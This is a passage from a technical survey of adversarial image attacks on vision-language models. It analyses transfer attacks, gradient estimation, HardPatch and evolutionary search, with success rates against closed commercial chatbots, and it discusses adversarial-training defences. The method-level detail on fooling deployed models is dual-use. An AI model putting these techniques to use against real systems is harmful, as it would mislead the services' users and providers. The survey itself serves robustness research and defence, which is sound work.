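The LoRA version of CoEvoAttack is harder to interpret. LoRA adapts a model by training a small number of added parameters, and Lin and colleagues report that this version updates only 0.81% of the parameters, which they present as a saving over full fine-tuning. But CoEvoAttack keeps the model frozen and changes only the image, so there is no fine-tuning to make more efficient. The LoRA version's four-task rate was 27.4%, far below the full attack's, although it fooled the model on at least three tasks for 58.8% of images. If LoRA altered the model under attack, these rates don't measure the robustness of the original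 Florence-2.

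## Gradient-based attacks on models whose gradients are hidden

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private, so an attacker can't run PGD on it directly. The attacker can still use gradients in two ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises an image on surrogates, which are models with public weights, and then submits it to the target. In gradient estimation, the attacker queries the target with slightly different images and estimates how its answer depends on the pixels. Both are alternatives to evolutionary search.

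### Matching a surrogate's features

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced AttackVLM, the model for most later transfer attacks on systems that describe images. The attacker chooses a target sentence yₜ and a surrogate such as CLIP, with an image encoder V and a text encoder E. AttackVLM can then pursue either of two objectives:

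- Sentence matching: maximise V(x + δ)·E(yₜ)
- Picture matching: maximise V(x + δ)·V(R(yₜ))

R is a generator that turns the target sentence into an image, and each product measures how similar two embeddings are. In both cases, PGD takes 100 steps under an L∞ limit of 8/255, using only the surrogate's gradients.

Picture-matched images transferred better to BLIP than sentence-matched ones, although sentence matching scored much higher on the surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/32. On the surrogate, unaltered photos had an average similarity of 0.14 to the target sentence, and pictures generated from that sentence had 0.31. Picture matching raised the photos' similarity to 0.30, and sentence matching raised it to 0.57. When BLIP described the images, its answers had an average CLIP text score against the target sentence of 0.755 for picture matching, 0.483 for sentence matching and 0.450 for unaltered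 photos.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues suspect that sentence matching overfits the surrogate, and the modality gap may explain how. An image that scores 0.57 against the sentence is much closer to it than real photos are to their own captions, so it has probably crossed part of the gap, as the fooling images of Freiberger and colleagues seem to have done. There is no reason to expect that crossing to have the same effect on another model. Picture matching relies on which photos the surrogate treats as similar, and another model is more likely to treat the same photos as similar.

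Even picture matching had little effect on some models. On LLaVA, a chat model that accepts images, it raised the average text score only from 0.388 to 0.400.

### Making an image less specific to its surrogates

Later attacks try to avoid overfitting the image to the surrogates. M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, uses three CLIP models together as surrogates. At each of 300 steps, it takes a random crop covering 50% to 100% of the altered photo, enlarges it to full size and moves its embedding toward that of a target picture. The perturbation therefore has to resemble the target in many partial views. Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the attacked models, so a high surrogate score was again misleading.

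FOA-Attack also compares parts of the two images. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (MLLMs are multimodal large language models), group the image tokens of each picture into a few clusters. The attack then looks for the cheapest way to pair the clusters of the altered photo with those of the target:

L = 1 − cos(V(x + δ), V(xₜ)) + 0.2 · Σ πₐᵦ · (1 − cos(uₐ, wᵦ))

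Here xₜ is the target image, uₐ and wᵦ are cluster centres from the two images, and πₐᵦ is the share of cluster a that the attack pairs with cluster b. If the target shows a dog on grass, one part of the altered image should gain dog-like features and another part grass-like ones.

FOA-Attack outperforms M-Attack partly because it gets a second try. It starts with three clusters and, if that fails, repeats the attack with five. The attacker presumably has to query the target to learn whether the first try failed. On 100 photos, M-Attack fooled GPT-4o 73% of the time, FOA-Attack with three clusters 76%, and FOA-Attack with the second try 81%. A fair comparison would also give M-Attack a second try.

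*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; LVLMs are large vision-language models) traces a weakness in M-Attack to its cropping. The gradients from two successive crops are nearly at right angles, even when the crops share most of their pixels. Moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every tile that a vision transformer reads. The revised method, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of about ten crops before each step. If the parts of the gradients specific to each crop are uncorrelated, averaging over K crops divides the variance of those parts by K and preserves the direction the gradients share. M-Attack-V2 also adds related pictures as extra targets and uses momentum.

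*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) revises FOA-Attack, which has to pair every cluster, even one with no good counterpart in the other image. The revision, IAU-FOA, relaxes this rule for weak matches and varies the brightness and colour balance during the search. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier attacks overfit because they match only the surrogate's final layer.

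### The "evolution triangle"

Despite its name, the adversarial evolution triangle is a gradient transfer method. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack*, form the triangle from three versions of one image: the unaltered photo x, the altered image from the previous step xᵢ₋₁ and the current one xᵢ. Each sample from the triangle is a weighted average:

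s = λ·x + β·xᵢ₋₁ + γ·xᵢ, where the weights add up to 1

If a pixel value is 100 in the photo, 104 in the previous image and 106 in the current one, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a sample value of 102.4. The attack computes the surrogate's gradient at several such samples and tries each resulting step on the current image. It picks the sample whose step moves the image furthest from its caption, then uses resized copies of that sample to compute the actual update.

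This method chooses among candidates, as evolutionary search does, but it generates every candidate from a gradient and keeps only one image for the next step, so there is no population or breeding. "Evolution" refers to the path the image takes during optimisation.

The attack transferred best when it sampled closest to the unaltered photo and next closest to the previous image. Like random crops, sampling from the triangle seems to work because it takes gradients at points other than the current image. Jia and colleagues add a theorem that their perturbations have weaker interactions between pixels. Earlier work had only correlated this property with better transfer, so the theorem doesn't establish that the images will transfer.

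Their attacks also worked better when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. With an L∞ limit of 8/255 and one changed word in the caption, attacks made on the surrogate ALBEF disrupted about 96% of text searches on TCL, which shares its architecture, but only about 56% and 57% on two versions of CLIP. These attacks were untargeted and also changed the text, so the rates aren't comparable with those for targeted attacks on chat models.

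### Success on closed commercial models

Most tests on closed models measure success in the same way. A language model compares the target model's descriptions of the altered photo and the target picture, and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score passes a threshold. M-Attack's original test used a threshold of 0.3 and FOA-Attack's used 0.5, both with an L∞ limit of 16/255. Two attacks from May 2026 have results at stricter thresholds, PRAF-Attack (*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*) and FRA-Attack (*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*).

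| Attack | Threshold | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0.3 | GPT-4o: 95% | Gemini 2.0: 78% | Claude 3.5: 29% |
| FOA-Attack | 0.5 | GPT-4.1: 77.3% | Gemini 2.0: 53.4% | Claude 3.7: 15.8% |
| PRAF-Attack | 0.8 | GPT-5.4: 17.7% | Gemini 3.1: 25.5% | Claude 4.7: 30.7% |
| FRA-Attack | 0.9 | GPT-5.4: 3.8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 4.0% | Claude Opus 4.6: 12.1% |

The threshold rises in every row, so the falling success rates don't show a steady improvement in robustness. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 95% at a threshold of 0.3, 60.3% at 0.5, 22.4% at 0.8 and 6.4% at 0.9. These figures come from three different tests, but the average similarity was 0.50 in the test that used the 0.5 threshold and 0.54 in the test that used 0.8 and 0.9. The attack had about the same effect on GPT-4o's descriptions in both, and the threshold accounts for most of the difference in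 success rates.

Even with a low threshold, a description must bear some resemblance to the target to count as a success. In FOA-Attack's test, one weak competing attack scored below 1% on all five closed models, so the judge rarely accepts unrelated descriptions. But a successful description may match the target only loosely. When M-Attack fooled GPT-4o on 95% of images, only 13% of the answers contained all the keywords that people had assigned to the target picture.

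Comparisons at a single threshold are more informative about the models. At a threshold of 0.8, M-Attack's success rate fell from 22.4% on GPT-4o to 2.1% on GPT-5.4, and PRAF-Attack's fell from 54.3% to 17.7%, so OpenAI's newer model was clearly harder to fool with these surrogates. But both attacks did slightly better on Anthropic's Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6.

Reasoning before answering gave little protection. FRA-Attack succeeded on 15.0% of images against Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning and 12.1% without it. Against GPT-5.4, it succeeded on 3.3% with reasoning and 3.8% without it. Jia and colleagues found similar results in 2025, and suggest that a model reasons about text after the same vulnerable encoder has misread the image.

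The success rate also depends on the perturbation limit. In M-Attack's original test, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% at 16/255 to 82% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255. On Claude 3.5, it fell from 29% to 5% and then 1% at the same limits.

The reported success rates of older attacks depend heavily on who tested them. With the same surrogate, limit and target, AttackVLM succeeded on 2% of images in M-Attack's test and 39.7% in FOA-Attack's, even though FOA-Attack used a stricter threshold for success. M-Attack's lead over AttackVLM on GPT-4o is therefore 93 percentage points in the first test and about 21 in the second.

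Zhao, Li and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of images against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 40%, 40% and 85% for the original M-Attack. Images made entirely on public models can therefore still mislead closed models from 2026. Because the judging threshold has such a large effect on success rates, these results don't establish that GPT-6 Astra is easier to fool than GPT-5.4.

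### Estimating a gradient from answers

Gradient estimation needs queries but no surrogate. Suppose F is the score that the attacker wants to raise. A small step of size σ in a direction u changes the score by about σ·(uᵀ∇F). Dividing the measured change by σ and multiplying by u gives the two-point estimator:

ĝ = [(F(x + σ·u) − F(x)) / σ] · u ≈ u·uᵀ·∇F

If the entries of u are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of u·uᵀ over random directions is the identity matrix, so the average of ĝ is the gradient. An attacker averages ĝ over N directions, which takes N + 1 queries, one for each direction and one for the shared value F(x).

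With only two pixel values, two directions can be enough to recover the gradient. If the true gradient is (3, 1), the slope is 4 along (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (4, 4) and (2, −2), which average to (3, 1).

This formula subtracts F(x), unlike the NES formula used by Ilyas and colleagues. This doesn't change the expected result, because the directions average to zero, but it removes a lot of noise. If the score is 0.50 and a step raises it to 0.51, the direction gets a weight proportional to 0.01 instead of 0.51.

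The estimate is poor when the image has many pixels. For an image with n pixel values and N normally distributed directions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(N/(N + n)). With 100 directions and 150,528 pixel values, the cosine is about 0.026. If all entries of the gradient are about equally large, only about 51% of the estimated signs are correct, so a PGD step gains about 2% of what it would gain with the true gradient.

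A very small step usually leaves the caption unchanged, which makes every difference zero, so the attacker has to use larger steps. If only three of 100 directions change the caption, those three determine the whole update, much as the best candidates do in an evolution strategy.

### Adding queries to transfer

AttackVLM uses this estimator as an optional second stage. It starts from the picture-matched image and takes F to be the similarity between the target's answer and the target sentence. It then makes eight updates with 100 random directions each, or about 800 queries, and keeps the total perturbation within 8/255. Zhao, Pang and colleagues measured the result with five CLIP text encoders. The average scores were:

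| Target model | Unaltered photo | Transfer by picture matching | Transfer plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Queries helped most where transfer had almost failed. On Img2Prompt, transfer added 0.015 to the score and queries added 0.315. This gain is surprisingly large, because an estimator that samples 100 directions should recover very little of the gradient. Perhaps a few directions happened to change the answer sharply and dominated the update, as in an evolution strategy. The scores rose on all five text encoders, so the attack didn't just exploit a quirk of one of them.

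It is less clear how much the transferred starting image contributes. To test this, Zhao, Pang and colleagues divided the perturbation limit between the transfer and query stages and found that a mixture worked best. But they ran this test on UniDiffuser, where transfer was already strong. On LLaVA, queries starting from the unaltered photo might have worked as well.

### HardPatch

HardPatch, introduced by Ai, Chen and colleagues in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026), uses only the target model's final text, with no surrogate for the model. They present it as the first attack of this kind on large vision-language models, though *Ask, Attend, Attack* (2024) had already searched with output text alone on smaller captioning models.

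HardPatch first selects where to change the image. It divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, blacks out one square at a time and queries the model with each version. A text encoder then compares each answer with the answer for the original image. If blacking out a square lowers the similarity to 0.7, the square's sensitivity is 0.3.

The attack replaces the most sensitive square with random noise δ and tries 200 random additions Δₖ to it. In a targeted attack, φₖ is 1 if the addition brings the answer closer to the target text and 0 otherwise. The update is:

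δ ← δ + d/‖d‖, where d = (1/200) · Σ φₖ·Δₖ

This keeps the helpful directions but ignores how much each one helped. If no addition helps, d is zero and the formula is undefined, which could easily happen when the answer stays the same. If the attack hasn't succeeded after 100 updates, HardPatch moves to the next square, up to four squares in total.

The formula for the random additions is also odd, because they don't average zero. Each entry is u·exp(u − 1), with u drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so the entries range from −0.14 to 1 and average 0.14. If 100 of the 200 additions count as helpful, d will be positive for almost every pixel value, and the update will mostly brighten the square. Ai and colleagues call the distribution normalised, so their program may subtract this average, although the printed formula doesn't.

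Confining the changes to one square should make the gradient easier to estimate. In a 224 × 224 image, a square has 3,072 values. With 200 directions and a smooth score, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be about 0.25 for the square, compared with 0.04 for the whole image. The results are consistent with this: under the same limit of 16/255, noise over the whole image needed about twice as many query steps and worked less well.

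Choosing the squares by sensitivity also helped. BLIP-2's captions had an average similarity to the target text of 0.833 with this order and 0.697 with a random one. Blacking out the chosen squares barely moved the answers toward the target, so the effect doesn't come from hiding the object. Unoptimised noise in the same squares would be a better control, because the main target was the single word "Unknown", and damage to the picture might move a model toward that answer more easily than toward a description of another scene.

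The comparison with other attacks is unreliable. Six of the scores for AttackVLM are identical to those that Zhao, Pang and colleagues published for random captions as targets, so they do not measure similarity to "Unknown". The stated limit in this comparison is 8/255, but HardPatch's scores there equal the averages of its main results. The stated limit for most of its experiments is 16/255, so HardPatch may have had twice the limit of the other attacks. The reported total of 100 to 300 queries is also hard to believe, since ranking the squares and making a single update take about 250.

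On closed models, Ai and colleagues report average similarities of 0.759 for GPT-4V and 0.772 for Claude 3.5. Both averages are below 0.8, the HardPatch threshold for a successful targeted attack, so the attack must have failed on some images by that standard.

### How do evolved images compare?

The most direct comparisons between evolution and gradient estimation use ordinary classifiers that return scores. In these comparisons, GenAttack and the shape search of *Art-Attack* each did better than NES under a shared limit. The results don't cover multimodal models or text answers.

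In captioning tests, "Ask, Attend, Attack" used the same target models and average perturbation limit as AttackVLM, but its better results may depend on easier target sentences. CoEvoAttack's transfer results also can't show whether attacks work better without gradients, because it uses gradients to make its images.

The other attacks aren't directly comparable with M-Attack because their limits or goals differ. Botocan and colleagues changed at most 16 pixels, each by any amount, while M-Attack changes every pixel by at most 16/255. The fooling images of Freiberger and colleagues don't have to resemble a photograph. The infrared patch of Hu and colleagues succeeds about as often on OpenAI's CLIP as M-Attack does on GPT-4o, but the patch only has to stop the model recognising a person, whereas M-Attack has to make the model describe a chosen scene.

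The high success rates reported on closed models in 2025 and 2026 come from gradient transfer attacks. The original tests of M-Attack and FOA-Attack compare them with other transfer attacks, not with evolved images, so they don't show whether evolution would do better or worse. A matched test would use the same photos, target pictures, perturbation limit and judge, and would report the additional queries the evolutionary attack needs.

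A simpler test on open models would replace the random-direction estimator in AttackVLM's second stage with an evolution strategy, keeping the same transferred starting image and the same 800 queries. Any difference in the scores would then come from how each method uses the target's answers.

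## Query cost compared

Giving two attacks 800 queries each makes a fair test only if both sides count the same thing. Published costs mix four quantities:

- **Target queries** go to the model under attack, whose provider can charge for them or limit their number.
- **Forward passes** are runs of any network on one image, including a surrogate or an image generator on the attacker's own computer.
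- **Gradient computations** run a network forwards and then backwards. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so one gradient computation costs about as much as three forward passes.
- **Elapsed time** depends on the hardware and on how many candidates can run at once.

A single candidate can add to several of these. In the latent-code search of Freiberger and colleagues, each candidate takes one pass through the decoder on the attacker's machine and one query to CLIP. But the query count depends on the service. Their pseudocode queries CLIP with one image and one caption at a time, so if a service accepted only one such pair per request, the attacker would need ten requests per candidate for ten captions.

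Attacks can rank quite differently by elapsed time than by number of queries. Suppose a service takes half a second to answer and accepts any number of images at once. An attack with 300 candidates and 100 generations would finish its 30,000 queries in 50 seconds. An attack that waits for each answer before choosing its next image would need more than four hours for the same number. An attack with a large population may therefore waste queries and still finish quickly, because it waits only once per generation.

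### Maximum, mean and median

Attacks usually stop as soon as they succeed, so the number of queries varies by image. The table shows three invented attacks on the same five images, each limited to 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Queries used on each image | Median over successes | Mean over successes | Mean with failures counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 200, 300, 400, 9,000 | 300 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
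| B | 500, 600, 700, 800, 900 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| C | 50, 60, 70, failed, failed | 60 | 60 | 4,036 |

Ranked from fewest to most queries, the order is C, A, B by the median over successes and C, B, A by the mean, because one hard image sharply raises A's mean. To fool the model on every image, B needs a limit of 900 queries and A needs 9,000, while C fails even at 10,000. C ranks first by both the median and the mean because they exclude the images it fails on.

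The comparison of search algorithms in *Ask, Attend, Attack*, the text-only captioning attack, has a similar problem. The genetic algorithm stopped improving after about 620 queries and the best form of differential evolution after about 1,860. But the genetic algorithm also ended with by far the lowest text score, so its low query count mostly reflects an early stall. A graph of success against queries avoids these problems because readers can compare attacks at any number of queries.

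### What the attacks on multimodal models spend

Botocan and colleagues allow up to 30,000 queries per image, but their main results don't give the mean or median number used. Their comparison with random search at the same budget therefore shows that evolution succeeds more often, but not how many queries it saves. On ALIGN, random patches reached an 85% success rate with the full budget, and evolution might have passed that level after 2,000 queries or after 25,000.

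The search for CLIPMasterPrints is far longer. For the ten painting titles, Freiberger and colleagues ran 18,000 generations of about 31 candidates, or 558,000 evaluations. (Hansen's formula rounds down and would give 30 candidates, or 540,000 evaluations.) For the 25 ImageNet classes, they ran 50,000 generations of 28, or 1.4 million evaluations. Their gradient attacks took 1,000 steps in both cases. If each step takes as much computation as three forward passes, evolution used about 190 times as much CLIP computation in the first test and about 470 times as much in the second, and its images still scored lower than those from the gradient attacks.

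The number of queries needed for UCGP, the infrared patch of Hu and colleagues, is harder to estimate. A population of 50 over 100 generations gives 5,000 trial patches, but each trial requires the embeddings of a whole set of images, and Hu and colleagues don't give the size of that set. With one simulated condition per image, the search would take 100,000 queries for a set of 20 images and 1.5 million for all 300.

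Two details could raise the total further. The pseudocode draws new images in every generation, then compares each trial patch with its parent. If the parent keeps its old score, the comparison mixes results from different images. If the search scores the parent again, the number of queries doubles. It is also unclear whether the 5,000 trials include the ones that MetaDE needs to tune its own settings.

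The table includes two attacks from the previous section for comparison. HardPatch uses 49 queries to rank its squares, then makes 100 updates in each of four squares, with up to 200 queries per update. M-Attack computes gradients on three surrogates at each of 300 steps.

| Attack | Target queries | Gradient computations | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved pixels or patches (Botocan and colleagues) | Up to 30,000 | None | One altered image |
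| CLIPMasterPrints, ten titles | 558,000 | None | One image for ten captions |
| CLIPMasterPrints, 25 classes | 1.4 million | None | One image for 25 captions |
| Gradient versions of CLIPMasterPrints | White-box | 1,000 | One image for 10 or 25 captions |
| UCGP | 5,000 × images per trial × conditions | None | One patch for many images |
| *Ask, Attend, Attack*, final stage | About 1,900 on average | One, on a surrogate | One altered image |
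| HardPatch | Up to 80,049 | None | One altered image |
| M-Attack | None | 900, on surrogates | One altered image |
| CoEvoAttack | White-box | 900 | One altered image |
| PGD with the same number of steps | White-box | 100 | One altered image |

These totals leave out the queries spent on choosing settings. Botocan and colleagues, for example, picked their population size and mutation scale by experiment.

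### How long Ask, Attend, Attack takes

Zeng and colleagues report time instead of queries. For one image, their attack took 151 seconds to reach a CLIP text score of 0.951. The simpler of the two grey-box attacks they compared it with took 29 seconds to reach 0.82, and the other, which adds queries, took 97 seconds to reach 0.85. On METEOR, their attack took 179 seconds to reach 0.75, the simpler grey-box attack took 62 seconds to reach 0.34, and the one with added queries took 119 seconds to reach 0.49.

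The three attacks stopped at different scores, so these times don't show which one reaches a given score fastest. The time at which the evolutionary attack passed 0.85 would be more useful. Zeng and colleagues accept that the evolutionary attack is slower and explain that the other two use real gradients. They consider the extra time acceptable because an attacker is rarely in a hurry.

The query count has to be calculated from other figures. The final stage took 46.5 generations on average, or about 1,900 queries. The standard deviation was 37 generations, so a search one standard deviation longer than average would need over 3,300 queries.

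The average doesn't match the timing. A generation of 40 candidates took 1.14 seconds, so 46.5 generations should take 53 seconds, but 151 seconds is enough for about 132 generations, or 5,300 queries. The timed image may have been a hard one. The timing may also have included the Ask stage, which the average leaves out. Either way, 1,900 queries is probably too low for the whole attack.

The timings also depend on the attacker running the captioning model locally. A generation took 0.41 seconds with 10 candidates and 2.56 seconds with 100, so each extra candidate added about 0.024 seconds. A remote service that took two seconds per caption and handled one image at a time would need about an hour for 1,900 queries.

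### Is CoEvoAttack faster than gradient optimisation?

Lin and colleagues claim that evolution makes their attack faster. They plot the average time per image and report that a gradient-based optimiser is slower than the evolutionary one "under matched search budgets", by a margin that grows with the budget. This is surprising because CoEvoAttack computes 900 gradients, nine in each of its 100 iterations, while PGD computes 100.

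It also has to score the nine candidates again after their gradient steps, in order to choose the best three. That adds about 900 forward passes. If a gradient computation costs three passes, CoEvoAttack does the work of 3,600 passes and PGD the work of 300, a ratio of 12. (Evolving the text adds almost nothing, since it only compares stored embeddings.)

Lin and colleagues never define a matched budget, and the definition can reverse the result. Suppose that one gradient takes 0.10 seconds and that a graphics processor computes nine at once in 0.25 seconds. Ignoring the extra scoring:

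| What the two attacks have in common | PGD | CoEvoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 iterations each | 10 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 900 gradient computations each | 90 seconds | 25 seconds |

CoEvoAttack is 2.5 times slower than PGD for the same number of iterations, but 3.6 times faster for the same number of gradient computations. It is faster only because PGD computes its gradients one after another. Nine independent PGD runs could share the processor the way CoEvoAttack's computations do, and would also take 25 seconds.

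The choice of loss might also explain the timing. CoEvoAttack differentiates only through the image encoder, whereas an attack on Florence-2's training loss must also differentiate through the text decoder. If the slower optimiser used that training loss, the speedup came from the choice of loss rather than from evolution. If both attacks take a constant time per iteration, the difference in seconds grows with the number of iterations even though the ratio stays the same, so the growing margin isn't evidence of a further effect.

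In their list of limitations, Lin and colleagues write that keeping two populations "still introduces additional computational cost". This fits the algorithm better than the claim of a saving does. The results also make the extra computation hard to justify. The version that evolves only the text seems to need about 100 gradients per image, and it succeeded on all four tasks almost as often as the full attack did with 900. Cutting the image population from nine to six required 300 fewer gradients and made no measurable difference to the results.

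### The price of a gradient without backpropagation

An attacker who sees only scores can still measure a gradient, by changing one pixel value at a time. The two-sided finite difference for value i is:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / (2h)

Here eᵢ is an array with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and h is the size of the change. If the loss is 0.53 when a pixel value rises by 2 and 0.49 when it falls by 2, the estimated slope is (0.53 − 0.49)/4 = 0.01 per level.

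Estimating one gradient with two-sided differences takes two queries for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, or 301,056 in total. One-sided differences reuse the loss of the unaltered image and need about half as many queries, but they are less accurate where the loss curves. A PGD attack of 100 steps would need about 30 million queries with two-sided differences. Backpropagation computes each gradient with about as much compute as three forward passes, around 100,000 times less than two-sided differences.

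This explains why early evolutionary attacks looked so query-efficient. Botocan and colleagues' query budget is a tenth of the number of queries needed to measure one full gradient. But an attacker can instead estimate the gradient from random directions or search at random without it, so evolutionary attacks have to outperform those methods.

### Evolution, gradient estimation and Square Attack

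The early comparisons used ordinary classifiers. In 2018, GenAttack needed about a quarter fewer queries than NES, a gradient-estimation method. In 2019, Laurent Meunier and colleagues did well in untargeted attacks by running a diagonal form of CMA-ES over coarse tiles instead of single pixels.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2020) then introduced a simpler method in *Square Attack*, which keeps one image instead of a population. The search starts with vertical stripes at the edge of the L∞ limit. At each step, it picks a random square, sets each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and each step uses one query.

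Their untargeted tests on Inception-v3 allowed up to 10,000 queries and an L∞ change of at most 5% of the pixel value range. The table compares Square Attack with the tiled CMA-ES and with Bandits, a gradient estimator that reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels.

| Attack | Failures | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| Tiled diagonal CMA-ES | 2.3% | 424 | 20 |
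| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

CMA-ES has the lower median query count, but Square Attack has the lower mean and fails less often. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the mean rises to about 640 for CMA-ES and 230 for Square Attack, so Square Attack is the better choice when every image must be attacked. The medians are so small that they mostly describe easy images. On VGG-16, Square Attack's median was a single query, so the starting stripes alone fooled the network at least half the time.

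Both leading methods change large blocks of pixels together. Much of the progress since GenAttack may therefore come from better perturbation patterns, which random local search can use as well as population methods can.

There is much less evidence for multimodal models. Botocan and colleagues compare evolution only with independent random tries, and Zeng and colleagues only with other evolutionary algorithms. Hu and colleagues cite Square Attack but test UCGP against infrared patterns and variants of itself. None compares evolution with Square Attack or a gradient estimator at the same number of queries. This test would be easy to run on CLIP, which returns a score for every caption just as a classifier does for every class. For scattered pixels and patches, *Sparse-RS* would be the natural baseline.

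It is less clear which method needs fewer queries when a captioning model returns only text. A varied population might help when small changes to the image leave the caption the same, but Square Attack starts with large changes, so it might work too.

### How constraints and short encodings change the bill

A region constraint or a short encoding reduces the number of values to search. This helps evolution, but it makes finite differences cheaper in direct proportion:

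| What the attacker controls | Numbers | Queries for a two-sided gradient | Gradients that 30,000 queries buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value of a 224 × 224 image | 150,528 | 301,056 | 0.1 |
| The 1,532 pixels of the X-shaped mask | 4,596 | 9,192 | 3.3 |
| A latent code for a 224 × 224 image | 3,136 | 6,272 | 4.8 |
| The 60 bends of UCGP's curved grid, on one image | 60 | 120 | 250 |
| The colours of 16 fixed pixels | 48 | 96 | 312 |

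Evolution is an obvious choice when the attacker's query budget is too small to estimate even one gradient of the full image. If the attack changes only 16 fixed pixels, the same budget is enough for about 312 gradient steps, more than many PGD attacks take. Evolution would still be useful for choosing the pixels' positions, since position has no gradient. A sensible hybrid would evolve the positions and use finite differences for the colours.

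In CLIPMasterPrints, the evolutionary search for the 25 ImageNet classes used 1.4 million evaluations, enough to estimate the gradient with respect to the latent code 223 times by two-sided finite differences. Freiberger and colleagues took 1,000 gradient steps in their white-box attacks, but 223 estimated steps might still have done as well as the evolutionary search or better, and they too would have needed only similarities. They didn't try this, so their results don't show that CMA-ES was a good use of the queries.

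A constraint can also increase the number of queries used. If few perturbations of the allowed shape fool the model, the search may use its whole query budget on an image for which no solution exists. Those queries add to the total, but a mean or median taken over successes excludes them.

### Spreading the cost over many uses

An attacker who can reuse a perturbation needs to run the search only once. CLIPMasterPrints used 558,000 evaluations for ten titles and 1.4 million for 25 classes, or about 56,000 per caption in both cases. That is nearly twice the limit Botocan and colleagues set for a single image, but the CLIPMasterPrints image also fits many captions that the search never used. Gradient-based search can cover more classes in fewer steps. Freiberger and colleagues used PGD to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in 1,000 steps, or one gradient computation per class, and these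 images still scored about as high as most real photos or higher.

Gradients also make it practical to produce adversarial images in bulk. To train a detector, Freiberger and colleagues made about 40,000 fooling images with 100 PGD steps each, or about 4 million gradient computations. The evolutionary version, at 1.4 million queries per image, would have needed about 56 billion queries.

The number of queries a universal patch saves depends on how many images the attacker has and how well the patch works on them. If UCGP's search took 100,000 queries, it would use fewer than separate 30,000-query searches from the fourth image onwards. Over 1,000 new images, a 94% success rate would mean about 106 queries per success. At 15%, the lowest rate for the OpenCLIP patch on other datasets, it would be about 670. Only an attacker who can read embeddings could save queries this way.

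## Defences, and training on evolved examples

A defender can change the model so that fewer perturbations fool it, or interfere with the search so that an attacker needs more queries to find one that works. Evolutionary search can help with the first approach by producing difficult training images.

### How ER-APT trains CLIP

ER-APT, which Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, is a form of adversarial training. The defender attacks the model during training and adjusts it to answer correctly anyway. Adjusting all of CLIP's weights would be expensive, so ER-APT leaves them fixed and learns a few prompt vectors, which are extra inputs that pass through the network alongside the words of a caption or the tiles of an image. It adds two to each of the first nine layers of both encoders.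 Training solves:

minimise over P the average of [ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here P stands for the prompt vectors. The inner maximum is the attacker's usual problem, and earlier methods approximate it with one PGD image per photo. ER-APT uses a population:

1. Start nine candidates from random noise within the L∞ limit of 1/255.
2. Move each one by a step of 1/255 along the sign of its own gradient, and clip it to the limit.
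3. Keep the three with the highest loss.
4. Add three mutated copies, with noise of up to a tenth of the limit, and three weighted averages of random pairs.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train the prompts on the three survivors.

CoEvoAttack later ran almost the same loop for 100 iterations. ER-APT runs it for two, so breeding affects the training images only once.

The prompt update combines two losses. The first is the error on the original photo, with a starting weight of 1. The second is the difference between the model's probabilities for the original and altered photos, with a starting weight of 1.5. From the third epoch, the loss that is falling faster gets less weight. For example, if the first loss drops to 80% of its previous value and the second to 95%, the weights become about 0.93 and 1.61.

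"Region" means the neighbourhood of perturbations around a photo, not part of the image, since every pixel can change. The population should cover this neighbourhood better than a single PGD image does. Jia and colleagues support this with a theorem. They conclude that if the average loss over the population is at most γ, and the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, then the loss at any allowed perturbation is at most γ + K·η, where η is that perturbation's distance from the nearest candidate.

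The theorem has two problems. First, an average loss of γ doesn't limit each candidate's loss to γ, because one of nine candidates could have a loss of 9γ. Second, η can't be small, because a 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values, and with that many, some allowed perturbation is always at least the limit ε away from all nine candidates. The unaltered photo is within ε of every allowed perturbation, so by this measure the population covers the region no better than the photo alone.

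### Accuracy and training cost

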